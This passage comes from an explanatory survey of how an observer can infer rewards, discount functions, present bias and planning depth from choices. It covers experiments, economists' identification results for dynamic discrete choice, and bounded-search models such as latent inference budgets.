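|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | Likes the small one | 180 | 3 | 1 |
| Exponential | Likes the small one | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | Likes the small one | 5 | 2 | 1 |
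| Exponential | Lookahead | 4 | 69 | 550 |
| Hyperbolic | Lookahead | 2 | 150 | 55 |
| Hyperbolic | Exponential | 35 | 24 | 210 |

No single test is best for separating every pair of explanations. Equal delays show which reward the agent prefers, and delays of 1 and 4 show whether its lookahead reaches the large reward. The number of trials needed also depends on which explanation is true. An exponential discounter sometimes takes the large reward, so about four trials are enough to identify it. An agent with n = 3 almost never does, so distinguishing it from an exponential discounter takes about 19 trials.

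Noise makes exponential and hyperbolic discounting slow to separate. With delays 4 and 7, the exponential agent values the rewards at 0.96 and 0.66, and the hyperbolic agent at 0.80 and 1.00. They prefer different rewards, so without noise one trial would be enough. But both agents are close to indifferent, and even after 24 trials the evidence will favour the wrong kind of discounting about 12 per cent of the time. Doubling both rewards cuts the average number of trials needed to six or seven, provided that the agent values a doubled reward twice as much and doesn't choose more carefully when the stakes rise.

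The figure of 24 also assumes that the observer knows an exponential discounter would have a δ of 0.7. If δ could be anything, the exponential discounter that behaves most like the hyperbolic agent has a δ of about 0.77, and the observer needs about 50 trials at each of the two pairs of unequal delays. No exponential discounter can favour the small reward at one pair of delays and the large one at the other, because adding 3 steps to both delays multiplies both values by the same number.

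### Starting midway and offering commitment

Some differences between planners appear only in situations that the agent would rarely reach on its own. In the gym example, if the agents ignore their own future errors, a sophisticated hyperbolic agent and an agent with a cut-off at n = 1 both value buying a membership at −1. With α = 0.5, each buys with probability 0.38, so this choice can't distinguish them. If they are placed inside the gym, however, the hyperbolic agent exercises with probability 0.38 and the cut-off agent with probability 0.999.

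Placing the agent in a state can also reveal whether it is resolute, meaning that it keeps the preferences it had when its plan started. A resolute agent that bought the gym membership itself exercises. If the observer puts it in the gym, its plan starts there, so it counts the effort in full and goes home. A naive agent goes home in both cases. This test assumes that placement changes nothing else, which may be false for people. Someone who paid for a membership may exercise to avoid wasting the money, and would then look resolute.

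The observer can separate naive from sophisticated agents by offering a commitment device, which removes a later option. Suppose a buyer can have the gym's exit locked until they have exercised. For the sophisticated agent, the lock turns a purchase worth −1 into one worth +1, so that agent will pay up to 1 for it. The naive agent expects to exercise anyway, so it will pay nothing. A patient agent will also pay nothing, so a refusal doesn't show that the agent is free of bias.

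Noise complicates the test, because an agent that foresees its own random errors has reason to want fewer options even if it is perfectly patient. With α = 0.5, a later choice between 7 and 3 is worth 6.52 to such an agent, so it would give up as much as 0.48 in reward to remove the 3. If the randomness comes from private bonuses, the choice is worth 7.25, and the agent would need at least 0.25 in extra reward to accept losing the 3. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) also cites experiments in which noise or confusion produced an apparent demand for commitment.

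Abandoned plans are another clue. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a naive agent may start towards a reward and give up partway, while a sophisticated one never does, because it correctly predicts whether it will finish. An agent that gives up without having learned anything new is therefore either noisy or at least partly naive.

### Known rewards and new environments

The observer can make the reward known by paying people for points and showing them how many points each outcome is worth. Anything odd in their choices must then come from the planner. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* describes such a task, in which people steer a spaceship between planets for three steps, choosing at each step between a certain move and a risky one. Because the points were known, the study could estimate planning depth, response noise and the discounting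 of uncertain outcomes separately. Older adults planned less deeply than young adults, chose more noisily and discounted uncertain outcomes more.

An observer who wants to learn what someone values must then apply the planner's settings to a task with unknown rewards. This assumes that people plan in a game for points the same way they plan their savings or lunch. It also assumes that in the game they care only about points, and not about other things such as finishing quickly.

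Changing the transitions can help identify unknown rewards. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on combining several environments in this way. The earlier impatient agent with k = 1 could have 5 now or 12 two steps later, and behaved exactly like an agent with rewards of 1 and 0. If the observer shortens the path so that the later reward is one step away, the first option becomes worse by 1 under the original rewards (5 − 12/2) but is still better by 1 under the others. With α = 2, the agent takes it with probability 0.12 under the original rewards and 0.88 under the others. If the observer knows k and α, only rewards of 5 and 12 fit the agent's behaviour in both environments.

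If k is unknown, a third environment, with the later reward three steps away, also determines k, but only if the observer is sure that the agent discounts hyperbolically. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 and rewards of 3 and 8 has the same choice probabilities as the hyperbolic agent in all three environments. Putting the later reward four steps away hardly helps to tell them apart, since both agents then take the immediate reward with probability 0.99. Adding 3 steps to both delays in the original choice works much better. The hyperbolic agent then takes the earlier reward with probability 0.18 and the exponential one with probability 0.56, so about ten trials are enough to distinguish them.

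All of this assumes that the outcomes keep their rewards when the environment changes, and that the agent knows how the new environment works. An exclusion restriction is a similar assumption for records of ordinary behaviour, where the observer can't arrange the changes.

### Comparing short stretches of behaviour

Instead of watching someone act, the observer can show them two short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot moving, and ask which they prefer. The answer depends partly on what the person thinks will happen after the clips end. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore score each clip by the rewards in it plus a value for the state in which it ends:

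score = R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

The person prefers the clip with the higher score, with Boltzmann noise. The observer estimates V together with R, and V contains the person's beliefs about the future, which may be false. Marklund and Van Roy prove a result for the case where the person compares clips by imagining some fixed way for each to continue. If R and V fit all of the person's preferences, then R ranks complete futures as the person does. The theorem also requires that the imagined future settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts.

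They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 25-square grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so liked clips ending in any corner. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square 0. If both clips end on the same square, V cancels out and learning is faster.

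The two clips should start on different squares, however, because potential shaping changes a clip's total reward by an amount that depends only on where the clip starts and ends. In the corridor with the two doors, each step had a reward of −1, but shaped rewards of 0 for each step to the right explained the same walk. Suppose one clip shows a walk from square 1 to square 3 and another shows only the last step, from 2 to 3. The shorter clip's total is higher by 1 under the original rewards, and the totals are equal under the shaped rewards. With α = 2, the person picks the shorter clip with probability 0.88 under the original rewards and 0.50 under the shaped ones.

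This test fails if people judge how good the robot's decisions were given where it started, since both clips show the best possible moves. Marklund and Van Roy show that, in that case, their method can still recover a suitable reward function if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct, but may not if those beliefs are false. Their experiment used simulated people who judged clips exactly as the model assumes, so it doesn't show how real people judge them.

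### Unable to see far, or indifferent to what is far

An agent that cannot see beyond three steps and one that sees further but doesn't value later rewards can have the same discount function, with weight 1 up to delay 3 and 0 afterwards. No choice of rewards and delays will separate them. The observer has to change how much the agent can work out, by giving it more thinking time, a larger search budget or a clearer display of what lies ahead. This should extend the agent's lookahead without changing how much it values later rewards.

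In the example with delays 1 and 4, extending the lookahead from 3 to 4 lets the agent take the large reward into account, and the probability of taking the small one falls from 1.00 to 0.0003. An agent that doesn't care about anything more than three steps away keeps taking the small reward however long it thinks.

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) varied thinking time in a three-stage task. People first chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to one of two further pairs of pictures and sometimes to the other. The second choice led in the same way to one of four final states, only one of which held a reward at any time. Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds.

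The study measured planning depth by what people did after a rewarded trial. A full planner aims for the rewarded final state. If the first transition was rare and the second was usual, it changes its first choice, because the other picture is the more reliable way there. If both transitions were rare, it repeats its first choice. A planner that looks only one stage ahead aims for the pair from which it last reached the reward, so it changes its first choice in both cases. Both groups showed a mixture of the two patterns, but having less time made one group rely more on the shallower pattern. The size of this effect is uncertain because each group had only 15 people.

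### When more thinking changes nothing

The shallow planners in this experiment still pursued a reward that lay beyond their search. Keramati and colleagues explain this by proposing that the agent simulates the first few steps, then adds a stored value, which is its memory of how well things usually go from there. An agent that ignored everything past the first stage would have seen no reward and chosen at random, which people did not do.

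Stored values can make the inference from thinking time fail. Suppose an agent searches three steps ahead and has learned from experience that the path to the large reward ends well. It already takes the large reward, so more time won't change its choice. More time also won't change the choice of an agent that learned its stored values while discounting heavily and still discounts that way when it searches further, because it cares little about distant rewards. An unchanged choice therefore doesn't show how far the agent searches, or whether it would care about a distant reward that its stored values had missed.

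*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* presents a model in which an agent searches less as its stored values become more accurate, because further search would add little. A practiced agent can therefore search very little and still take distant rewards into account. The observer should use an unfamiliar task, or move the distant reward and tell the agent its new location, so that the stored values are out of date.

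The observer also has to impose the time limit. Online chess players choose how long to think, and *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that they spend more time on moves where computation helps more, and that better players do this somewhat more strongly. Comparing quick moves with slow ones would therefore mix the effect of thinking longer with the effect of the kind of position. An agent given extra time may also leave it unused, or search further without reaching the reward.

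A change in behaviour can mislead the observer as well. If thinking for 3 steps postpones both rewards, and the agent decides at the start, delays of 1 and 4 steps become 4 and 7. A hyperbolic discounter will then shift its preference towards the larger, later reward, as if it had looked further ahead. The observer should keep the delays the same, measured from the moment the agent decides.

### Discounting without delay

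Enke and colleagues removed the delay but kept the calculation. They asked people to value, for example, "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4 per cent and the money came immediately. The correct answer follows from exponential discounting with δ = 0.96, and any other answer loses money. People still produced the hyperbolic pattern, undervaluing payments shrunk a few times and overvaluing payments shrunk many times. The decline in their apparent impatience was 86 per cent as strong as in choices about real delays. Fitting a quasi-hyperbolic model to these immediate payments gave β = 0.85.

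Another experiment made choices about delayed money harder by writing the amounts or dates as sums, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and setting a 25-second time limit. The hyperbolic pattern became stronger. The sums and the time limit were always used together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. But a pure preference for early rewards should not depend on either, so an observer who fitted a discount function to these choices would have mistaken some of the effect of difficulty for impatience.

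Adding the same delay to both options avoids this error because it leaves the interval between them unchanged. In choices that involved waiting, a common delay lowered people's annual discount rate by about 4 percentage points, as present bias predicts. In the version without waiting, the corresponding change raised the rate by about 4 points. Making the choices harder also did not strengthen the effect of the common delay. These results support using delays 4 and 7 in the example to test discounting. However, the effect was much smaller than the fitted discount curves implied, so detecting it will take many trials. The choices that involved waiting in this comparison were hypothetical, and all of them concerned money, so the relative influence of error and impatience may differ for food or effort.

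### Randomness and effort

An observer can also reduce the benefit of thinking instead of the time for it. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, had people walk down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step. Each chest showed a number of points from 1 to 9, so the rewards were known. Each of three groups of 100 people faced one kind of randomness, at five levels. In one group, some chests gave a random number of points instead of the number shown; in another, the chests further down changed their contents at every step; in the third, the game sometimes reversed the player's move.

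As randomness increased, people spent less time on their first choice, with a drop of between a third and a half at the highest level. Lei and colleagues compared models of how people adapted, and those in which people considered the same part of the tree but became less sensitive to differences in value fitted better than those in which people considered less of the tree. In the terms used here, α fell while n stayed fixed, so an observer who expected reduced effort to shorten the lookahead would have missed the change.

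Reduced effort may not explain all of the fall in α. If three quarters of the chests have values unrelated to their labels, a difference of 4 between two labels corresponds to an average difference in value of only 1. If someone allowed for this and their α stayed the same, a model that assumes the labels are accurate would estimate that their α had fallen to a quarter of its original value. Lei and colleagues reject models that calculate expected values, because these predict indifference when all the chests are random, and people still followed the labels in that case. But people might partially allow for the randomness, so the shorter thinking times are better evidence of reduced effort than the fall in α.

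An earlier version of the study, *Human planning in stochastic environments*, reported the same pattern in thinking times but said that planning depth fell. Depth and noise are easy to confuse in random trees, because a person who ignores the later chests looks careless to an observer who includes those chests in the calculation.

Specially arranged trees would separate the two. Suppose the next chest holds 7 points on the left and 4 on the right, and the best path on the left is worth 15 points more in total than the best path on the right. An agent that counts only the next chest, with α = 1, goes left with probability 0.95, and so does an agent that counts whole paths, with α = 0.2. If the observer rearranges the later chests so that the best path on the right is worth 3 points more, the first agent still goes left with probability 0.95, but the second does so with probability 0.35.

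## Separating the parameters in records of ordinary behaviour

Most observers, such as an economist with tax returns or shop receipts, have to work with the choices people happened to face. Since the 1990s, economists have studied what such records reveal about discounting, and their first important result was negative.

### Many discount factors fit the same choices

Suppose the people in a town decide this year whether to take a training course, and next year whether to take a job. Skipping the course and staying at home each have a reward of 0. The course has an unknown immediate reward r, which may be negative. All randomness comes from private bonuses, as economists usually assume, and rewards are scaled so that α = 1.

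Next year is the last, so choices then depend only on immediate rewards. About 95 per cent of trained people and 73 per cent of untrained people take a job, so a job is worth 3 with training and 1 without. Having the choice is worth a little more than the job itself, because a person can stay at home when the bonuses favour it. With logit choice, the value of having the choice is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying at home, which is 3.05 with training and 1.31 without. Training raises next year's value by the difference, 1.74.

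If half the people take the course, the log odds of taking it are 0, so

0 = r + 1.74δ

The observer has one equation and two unknowns. People may be patient and dislike the course (δ = 0.9, r = −1.56), or they may care nothing about next year and be indifferent to the course (δ = 0, r = 0). Every value of δ in between also fits, with a matching r. Watching more people doesn't separate the two parameters, because it only confirms that half of them train.

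Rust proved in 1994 that this problem is general, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. Once the observer fixes the reward of one action in each state, exactly one reward function reproduces all the choice probabilities for each δ. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible δ, such as 0.95, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) note in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Their choice affects their predictions. If the trained job became worth 4, the predicted share taking the course would rise from 50 per cent to 71 per cent with δ = 0.9 and to 62 per cent with δ = 0.5, but would not change with δ = 0.

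### A variable that changes only the future

The same calculation can be run in reverse if the observer finds a second town where the trained job is already worth 4 and everything else is the same. There the value of facing next year's choice after training is 4.02, which is 0.97 higher than in the first town. If 68 per cent of people in the second town take the course, their log odds are 0.75, and

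δ = 0.75 / 0.97 = 0.78

The first town's equation then gives r = −1.35. This method relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some observed variable changes people's future prospects but not their present reward. Here the variable is the pay for trained work, so the course must be equally pleasant in both towns.

Abbring and Daljord collect examples from applied work. In one, from Finkelstein and colleagues, American patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of further prescriptions until their drug spending for the year reached $2,510, and the full cost for a while after that. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after crossing the threshold, while one who looks ahead cuts back when approaching it. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug benefits a patient equally at two spending levels below the threshold. In another example, drivers collect points towards a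 reward each time they buy petrol, and buy more often as the reward gets closer. The restriction here is that a tank of petrol is worth the same however many points the driver has.

If the restriction is false, the estimate of δ can be wrong. Suppose the second town's course is also more pleasant by 0.3. Then the future accounts for only 0.45 of the change in log odds, and δ is actually 0.47. Data from two towns can't reveal this mistake, because they give two equations for two unknowns. A third town with different pay would test the restriction, since each pair of towns should give the same δ. Abbring and Daljord show that a model with exclusion restrictions can fail to fit the data, whereas an unrestricted model can fit any data. But a false restriction may also fit, so the observer still needs outside reasons to believe it.

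The estimate of δ also depends on what the observer assumes about noise. If the randomness consists of errors that people foresee, the better job raises the value of next year's choice by 1.07 instead of 0.97, and δ falls from 0.78 to 0.70. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that δ could be anywhere between 0 and 1 if the observer assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the private bonuses.

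Finally, these models assume that people know how their actions affect their prospects. Someone who hasn't heard about the better pay, or doesn't know that the drug subsidy stops at $2,510, will not respond to it and so will look impatient.

### When one response fits two discount factors

In the training example, the observer could calculate next year's value without knowing δ, because no rewards came after that year. In a longer problem, next year's value includes later rewards, so it depends on δ. The response to the excluded variable is then δ multiplied by a difference in future value that also depends on δ.

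Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which the log odds differ by 0.04 between two states with the same present reward. The future values differ by about 0.12 if the discount factor δ is 0.34, and by about 0.04 if it is 0.95. Multiplying either difference by its δ gives about 0.04, so the agent may care little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. In general, an exclusion restriction leaves a finite number of possible values for δ, if the observer can rule out values very close to 1. Many applied researchers had assumed that it always leaves only one.

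Only one value of the discount factor δ fits the behaviour when some action erases the past. In a study by Rust, the manager of a bus fleet decides when to replace engines. A replacement resets the mileage to zero, so what happens afterwards doesn't depend on how worn the old engine was. The observer can then calculate the difference in future value from next period's choices alone, as in the training example. If the same action must be repeated for several periods to erase the effects of a choice, the number of possible values of δ is at most that number of periods. Even for the buses, the observer needs an exclusion restriction, such as two mileages with equal running costs, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that one holds there.

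### Adding present bias

A quasi-hyperbolic discounter gives next year a weight of βδ, so the towns in the training example determine only the product. The estimate of 0.78 could mean that β = 1 and δ = 0.78, or that β = 0.80 and δ = 0.97. To separate the two, the observer needs to know how people respond to something further in the future.

Suppose another course pays off after two years, with no decision in between, and people give that payoff a weight of βδ² = 0.70. Dividing by 0.78 gives δ = 0.90 and β = 0.87. But small errors in the second weight change the estimate of β considerably. If that weight is really 0.74, β is 0.82, and if it is 0.66, β is 0.92.

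When people do make a decision in between, the value of the first choice depends on what they expect to do later. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume that people are sophisticated, meaning that they correctly predict their later choices. The observer can therefore infer what people expected from what they later chose. This eliminates the unknown rewards and expectations and turns each exclusion restriction into a polynomial equation in β and δ with coefficients from the data.

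Two such equations usually have a finite number of solutions. In a problem with T periods and restrictions in periods a and b, there are at most (T − a)(T − b) solutions. For example, restrictions in the first two of ten periods leave at most 72 pairs of β and δ. If the problem has no end, the limit is the square of the number of states. Many of the solutions may not be possible values of β and δ. The result fails if the two equations share a factor. They do when both restrictions concern the second-to-last period, because both equations then contain only the product βδ.

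With exact choice probabilities, three periods can be enough to find both parameters, but Abbring and colleagues show that real samples may be far too small. They simulated three choices by each of a million people with β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates were spread along the curve βδ = 0.40, so the data determined the product fairly well but not β and δ separately. An observer might therefore estimate β = 0.50 and δ = 0.80, which would give a reward five steps away a weight of 0.16, more than six times the true weight of 0.025.

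They say the problem arises because β and δ can replace each other in most terms of the equations. The clearest sign of present bias is a preference reversal, but exclusion restrictions capture reversals only indirectly. They suggest looking instead for people who use commitment devices.

### The mammography study

In 2015, Fang and Wang made the first attempt to use exclusion restrictions to identify present bias. Their model has a third unknown, the present bias that people expect their later selves to have. They applied it to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, which has an immediate cost and mostly later benefits, and found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

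Their main theorem stated that enough exclusion restrictions identify all three parameters and the rewards for almost all data sets that the model can generate. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this theorem has no implications for identification. The proof uses a system with more equations than unknowns, which has no solution for almost all data sets if a technical condition holds. It then concludes that the true parameters must be the only solution for data the model generates, which doesn't follow.

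A version of one of their examples shows the gap. Suppose a model has two unknowns and predicts three measurements, each equal to the sum of the unknowns. Three numbers picked at random will almost never be equal, so almost no data set fits the model. But if the measurements are 5, 5 and 5, the unknowns could be 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or any other pair that sums to 5. A statement about "almost all" data sets therefore leaves out the ones the model can generate, which are the only ones that matter.

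This criticism does not show that the mammography estimates are wrong. Abbring and his co-authors think the model may be identified, but nobody had a general proof when they wrote. Partial naivety makes identification difficult because people act on wrong predictions of their own later choices, and the observer sees only the choices. Mahajan and colleagues proved identification for partly naive people, but in a model with three periods and a particular set of exclusion restrictions.

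### Approaching a deadline

Time can serve as the excluded variable. If rewards stay the same from year to year but the problem ends on a fixed date, only people's prospects change as the end approaches. Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses this to find a single pair of β and δ. With J states, the method needs at least 3J − 1 periods of data, or 14 for five states.

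Tsubota tested the approach on simulated people with five states, 16 periods, β = 0.85 and δ = 0.90. With 10,000 people, the estimates of β averaged 0.83, but their standard error was 0.197, so a typical sample of that size could not rule out β = 1 (no present bias). The rewards were much easier to estimate, with standard errors of about 0.01 or less, partly because the simulation described them with only two numbers. An observer who mainly wants the rewards may therefore estimate them well even when the discounting remains uncertain, provided the assumed form of the rewards is right.

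All the results so far assume logit noise and people who know the true transition probabilities. They differ in other ways:

| Study | Agent | Horizon | Main extra assumption | What the choices determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbring and Daljord | exponential | finite or infinite | one exclusion restriction | usually a finite set of values of δ |
| Fang and Wang | possibly naive | infinite | several exclusion restrictions | not proved |
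| Abbring and colleagues | sophisticated | finite or infinite | two exclusion restrictions | usually a finite set of pairs of β and δ |
| Tsubota | sophisticated | finite | rewards constant over time | one pair of β and δ |

### Several people with the same rewards

Machine-learning researchers usually treat the discount factor as known. According to Rawat and Rust, however, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers can identify both the rewards and the discount factors by observing agents who share a reward function but plan over different horizons.

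A small example shows why a second agent helps. Ann and Ben both face two optional errands. The first brings a benefit worth 2 after one step and the second brings the same benefit after two steps. The observer knows the size of the benefit but not how unpleasant the errands are. With α = 1, the log odds of doing the errands are r₁ + 2δ and r₂ + 2δ². If Ann and Ben dislike each errand equally, subtracting Ben's log odds from Ann's removes r₁ and r₂:

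- first errand: 2(δ_Ann − δ_Ben) = 0.80
- second errand: 2(δ_Ann² − δ_Ben²) = 1.12

Dividing the second equation by the first shows that the two discount factors add up to 1.4. They differ by 0.4, so Ann's is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. The observer can then work out r₁ and r₂ from either person's choices.

This calculation depends on knowing the form of the discount function. Two hyperbolic discounters, with k = 0.012 and k = 0.70, would produce the same two differences. A third errand with a longer delay could distinguish the two forms. The assumption of shared rewards is harder to check. If Ben does the first errand less often because he dislikes it more, the observer will attribute some of that dislike to impatience.

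### When people finish a task

Some days are busier than others, so a person who puts off a tedious task until the last day may be patient and waiting for a quiet day rather than present-biased. The nine-day procrastination example fits present bias, but in that example the task is equally burdensome every day and the observer knows how burdensome it is.

Suppose a form is due tomorrow, and half the people complete it today. They may have β = 1 and face a cost of 1 or 2 each day, with equal probability. The expected cost of waiting is 1.5, so they do it today only if today's cost is 1. Or they may have β = 0.5 and face a cost of 1 or 5, again with equal probability. Tomorrow's cost feels like 1.5 on average, so they also do it today only if today's cost is 1. An observer who sees only when people finish cannot tell the two cases apart.

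Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that longer records don't help. They assume that the net benefit of doing the task is drawn each day from the same distribution, and that the observer knows the exact probability of finishing on each day. A day's finishing rate is the share of those still waiting who finish that day. If these rates never fall as the deadline approaches, then for any β and any δ, some distribution of net benefits reproduces them exactly, whether people are sophisticated or fully naive. An observer therefore can't learn anything about present bias or naivety from finishing times alone, even if δ is known.

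The result is testable in one respect, because in this model finishing rates cannot fall as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β. Falling rates would therefore count against the whole model, but only if the people observed are alike. In a mixed group, those who tend to finish early leave first, so the group's rate can fall even though each person's rate rises.

The ambiguity can be severe even when the observer knows a lot about the costs. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, people have ten days to pay a parking fine and owe an extra $5 if they miss the deadline. The hassle of paying follows a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. On each day, the chance of paying differs by less than one percentage point between people with β = 1 and people with β = 0.7 who face a different log-normal distribution. In both groups, just over half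 of those who still owe the fine on the last day pay it then, so a rush at the deadline is not evidence of present bias.

Observers often resolve this by assuming a particular distribution, which can determine the answer. In another example, perfectly patient people have five days to do a compulsory task whose net benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. About 16 per cent of them finish on the last day. Heidhues and Strack then estimate β from the position of an observer who knows that δ = 1 and knows the mean and variance of the benefits, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution.

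| Assumed distribution | Estimated β (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 to 0.57 |

The normal distribution fits best, and an observer could hardly tell from a realistic sample that it was wrong. An observer who chose the best-fitting model would conclude that these patient people were naive and present-biased. The extreme-value distribution in the last row is the Gumbel distribution behind the logit formula. It is a convenient assumption, but here it gives the largest error.

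To learn more, the observer needs to know how much people value waiting, for example from what they would pay each day to have someone else do the task immediately. For a patient person waiting for a quiet day, this value falls quickly as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances remain. It falls more slowly for a present-biased person. Heidhues and Strack show that such data can narrow down β for sophisticated people, but may need to cover many days. In the five-day example the extra data barely help, but with 20 days they determine β closely if the observer knows that δ = 1.

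In this model, it does not help to ask whether people want an earlier deadline. An extra day gives them another chance of a low cost, and if they don't use it, they face the same problem one day later. Even sophisticated people with strong present bias therefore never want to shorten the time allowed. Some students set themselves early deadlines, so either they are not quasi-hyperbolic discounters or they expect their costs to change. As an example of changing costs, suppose a compulsory task costs 0.9 today, 1 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after, and β = 0.5. A sophisticated person waits today and knows that they would wait again tomorrow, so they would like tomorrow to be the last day.

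## Estimating how far ahead an agent looks

The economists' methods estimate how much weight people give to the future, and assume that people can see all of it. But an agent that stops planning early chooses well when a good plan is easy to find and badly when one is hard to find, even if the rewards and delays are the same. An observer can model planning as a search that stops when a budget runs out, and infer the budget from these choices.

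### A hidden budget

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent looking for stars in a maze. The agent walks to a blue star when that is the only one, and to an orange star when it can have either. In another maze, the path to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the agent settles for the blue one. Boltzmann noise cannot explain the change, because the noise depends only on each action's true value, which is the same in both two-star mazes.

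Their latent inference budget model assumes a planner that works in rounds, for example by searching one step further each time. At every decision, the agent draws a number of rounds, b, from a distribution that may differ between agents. It then acts on whatever the planner has found after b rounds. The observer cannot see b, so the probability of an action is a sum over all possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | agent) × P(a | s, R, b)

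The observer then looks for the reward function R and the budget distributions that make the observed actions most probable.

The corridor example shows the effect of the hidden budget. The red door is worth 4, the blue door is worth 10, and each step has a reward of −1. The person stands on square 1, one step from the red door and three from the blue one, and α = 0.5.

| Budget | Left seems worth | Right seems worth | Probability of going right |
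|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 2 steps | 3 | −2 | 0.08 |
| 3 steps | 3 | 7 | 0.88 |

Suppose the observer thinks the person is equally likely to prefer blue or red (with the two values swapped), and the person goes left. If the observer assumes a three-step search, the probability that the person prefers blue falls from 0.50 to 0.14. If the observer thinks all three search budgets are equally likely, it falls only to 0.41, because someone who prefers blue but searches one or two steps would also go left.

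Computing the sum requires the planner's answer at every budget. Jacob and colleagues reduce the computation by using anytime algorithms, which produce a usable answer after each round and build on it in the next. One search of 20 rounds gives the answers for all budgets from 1 to 20, whereas 20 separate searches would take 210 rounds. Their method returns only the best-fitting combination of rewards and budgets, so unlike a joint posterior, it does not show whether a different combination fits nearly as well.

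### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tried the model on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps walked through a maze with five exits, and the observer had to infer both the budgets and the reward of each exit.

The second task used records of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener must pick it out. A speaker whose target is purple may call it "blue" if another colour is also purple. Choosing "blue" takes a round of reasoning about what the listener will think, and the budget is the number of such rounds.

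In the third task, the model predicted people's moves in online chess. The planner grows a tree of possible continuations, and the budget is the number of times it extends the tree.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The rival model fits Boltzmann noise in the maze and colour tasks, and in chess it fits how closely players stick to the moves that look natural before any search. For colours and chess, the researchers fitted a separate budget distribution to each group of players or games.

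| Task | Fitted budget | Rival model | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 44 | 20 | 5 |
| Colours, grouped by players' skill | 84.0 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Colours, grouped by difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 44.17 | 43.77 | 42.06 |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | 44.17 | 43.84 | 42.06 |
| Chess, grouped by time allowed | 44.15 | 43.61 | 42.06 |

The budget model has a large advantage only in the maze, where the simulated agents followed that model exactly. The rivals also scored below the 25 per cent that random guessing among four moves would give there, so beating them is a weak test. With about 4,700 test rounds for colours and 12,000 test moves for chess, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The chess results all favour the budget model, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the colour results are mixed.

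An observer could learn something about people's planning from the estimated budgets, even though the model hardly improves predictions. In the maze, the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model estimated about the same noise for all five agents. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, and stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, the estimated budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

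Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about 6 million moves to evaluate positions, then fitted the chess players' budgets, rather than inferring values and budgets together. The network's evaluations serve as the stored values described earlier, so a small fitted budget does not show that a player ignores distant consequences.

### Planning a little, acting and planning again

A person who leaves the house without their keys may have planned only the walk to the bus stop. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents of this kind. The agent draws a random limit on how many situations it will examine, searches until it reaches that limit, and carries out the partial plan it has found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it draws a new limit and searches again.

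A rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal guides the search, so the agent heads in a promising direction even when the goal is farther ahead than it searches. But the agent may get stuck. In one puzzle, each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that wants a blue gem behind two doors uses its only key on the first door because that brings it closer to the gem, and then it can go no further.

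The observer follows such an agent with a particle filter, as Zhu and colleagues did for forgetful agents. Each particle combines a possible goal with a partial plan, and the program extends the plan only when the agent reaches the end of that plan. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which uses a later version of this planner, gives the computation for an exact simulation as the number of goals times the budget times the number of steps. The number of goals is the main difficulty in that paper, because it considers goals that an observer cannot list in advance.

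Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their limited-search method with a Boltzmann planner that computes a full policy for every goal, and the results mostly show that limited search saves computation. On a computer-security task with 20 possible goals, their method ranked the true goal first in 87 per cent of cases after three quarters of the agent's actions, against 5 per cent for the Boltzmann planner, which had not finished its calculations. When the researchers supplied in advance the situations that would occur, the Boltzmann planner reached 100 per cent. On a small taxi task, where it could finish without this help, it scored 92 per cent against 67 for the limited-search method.

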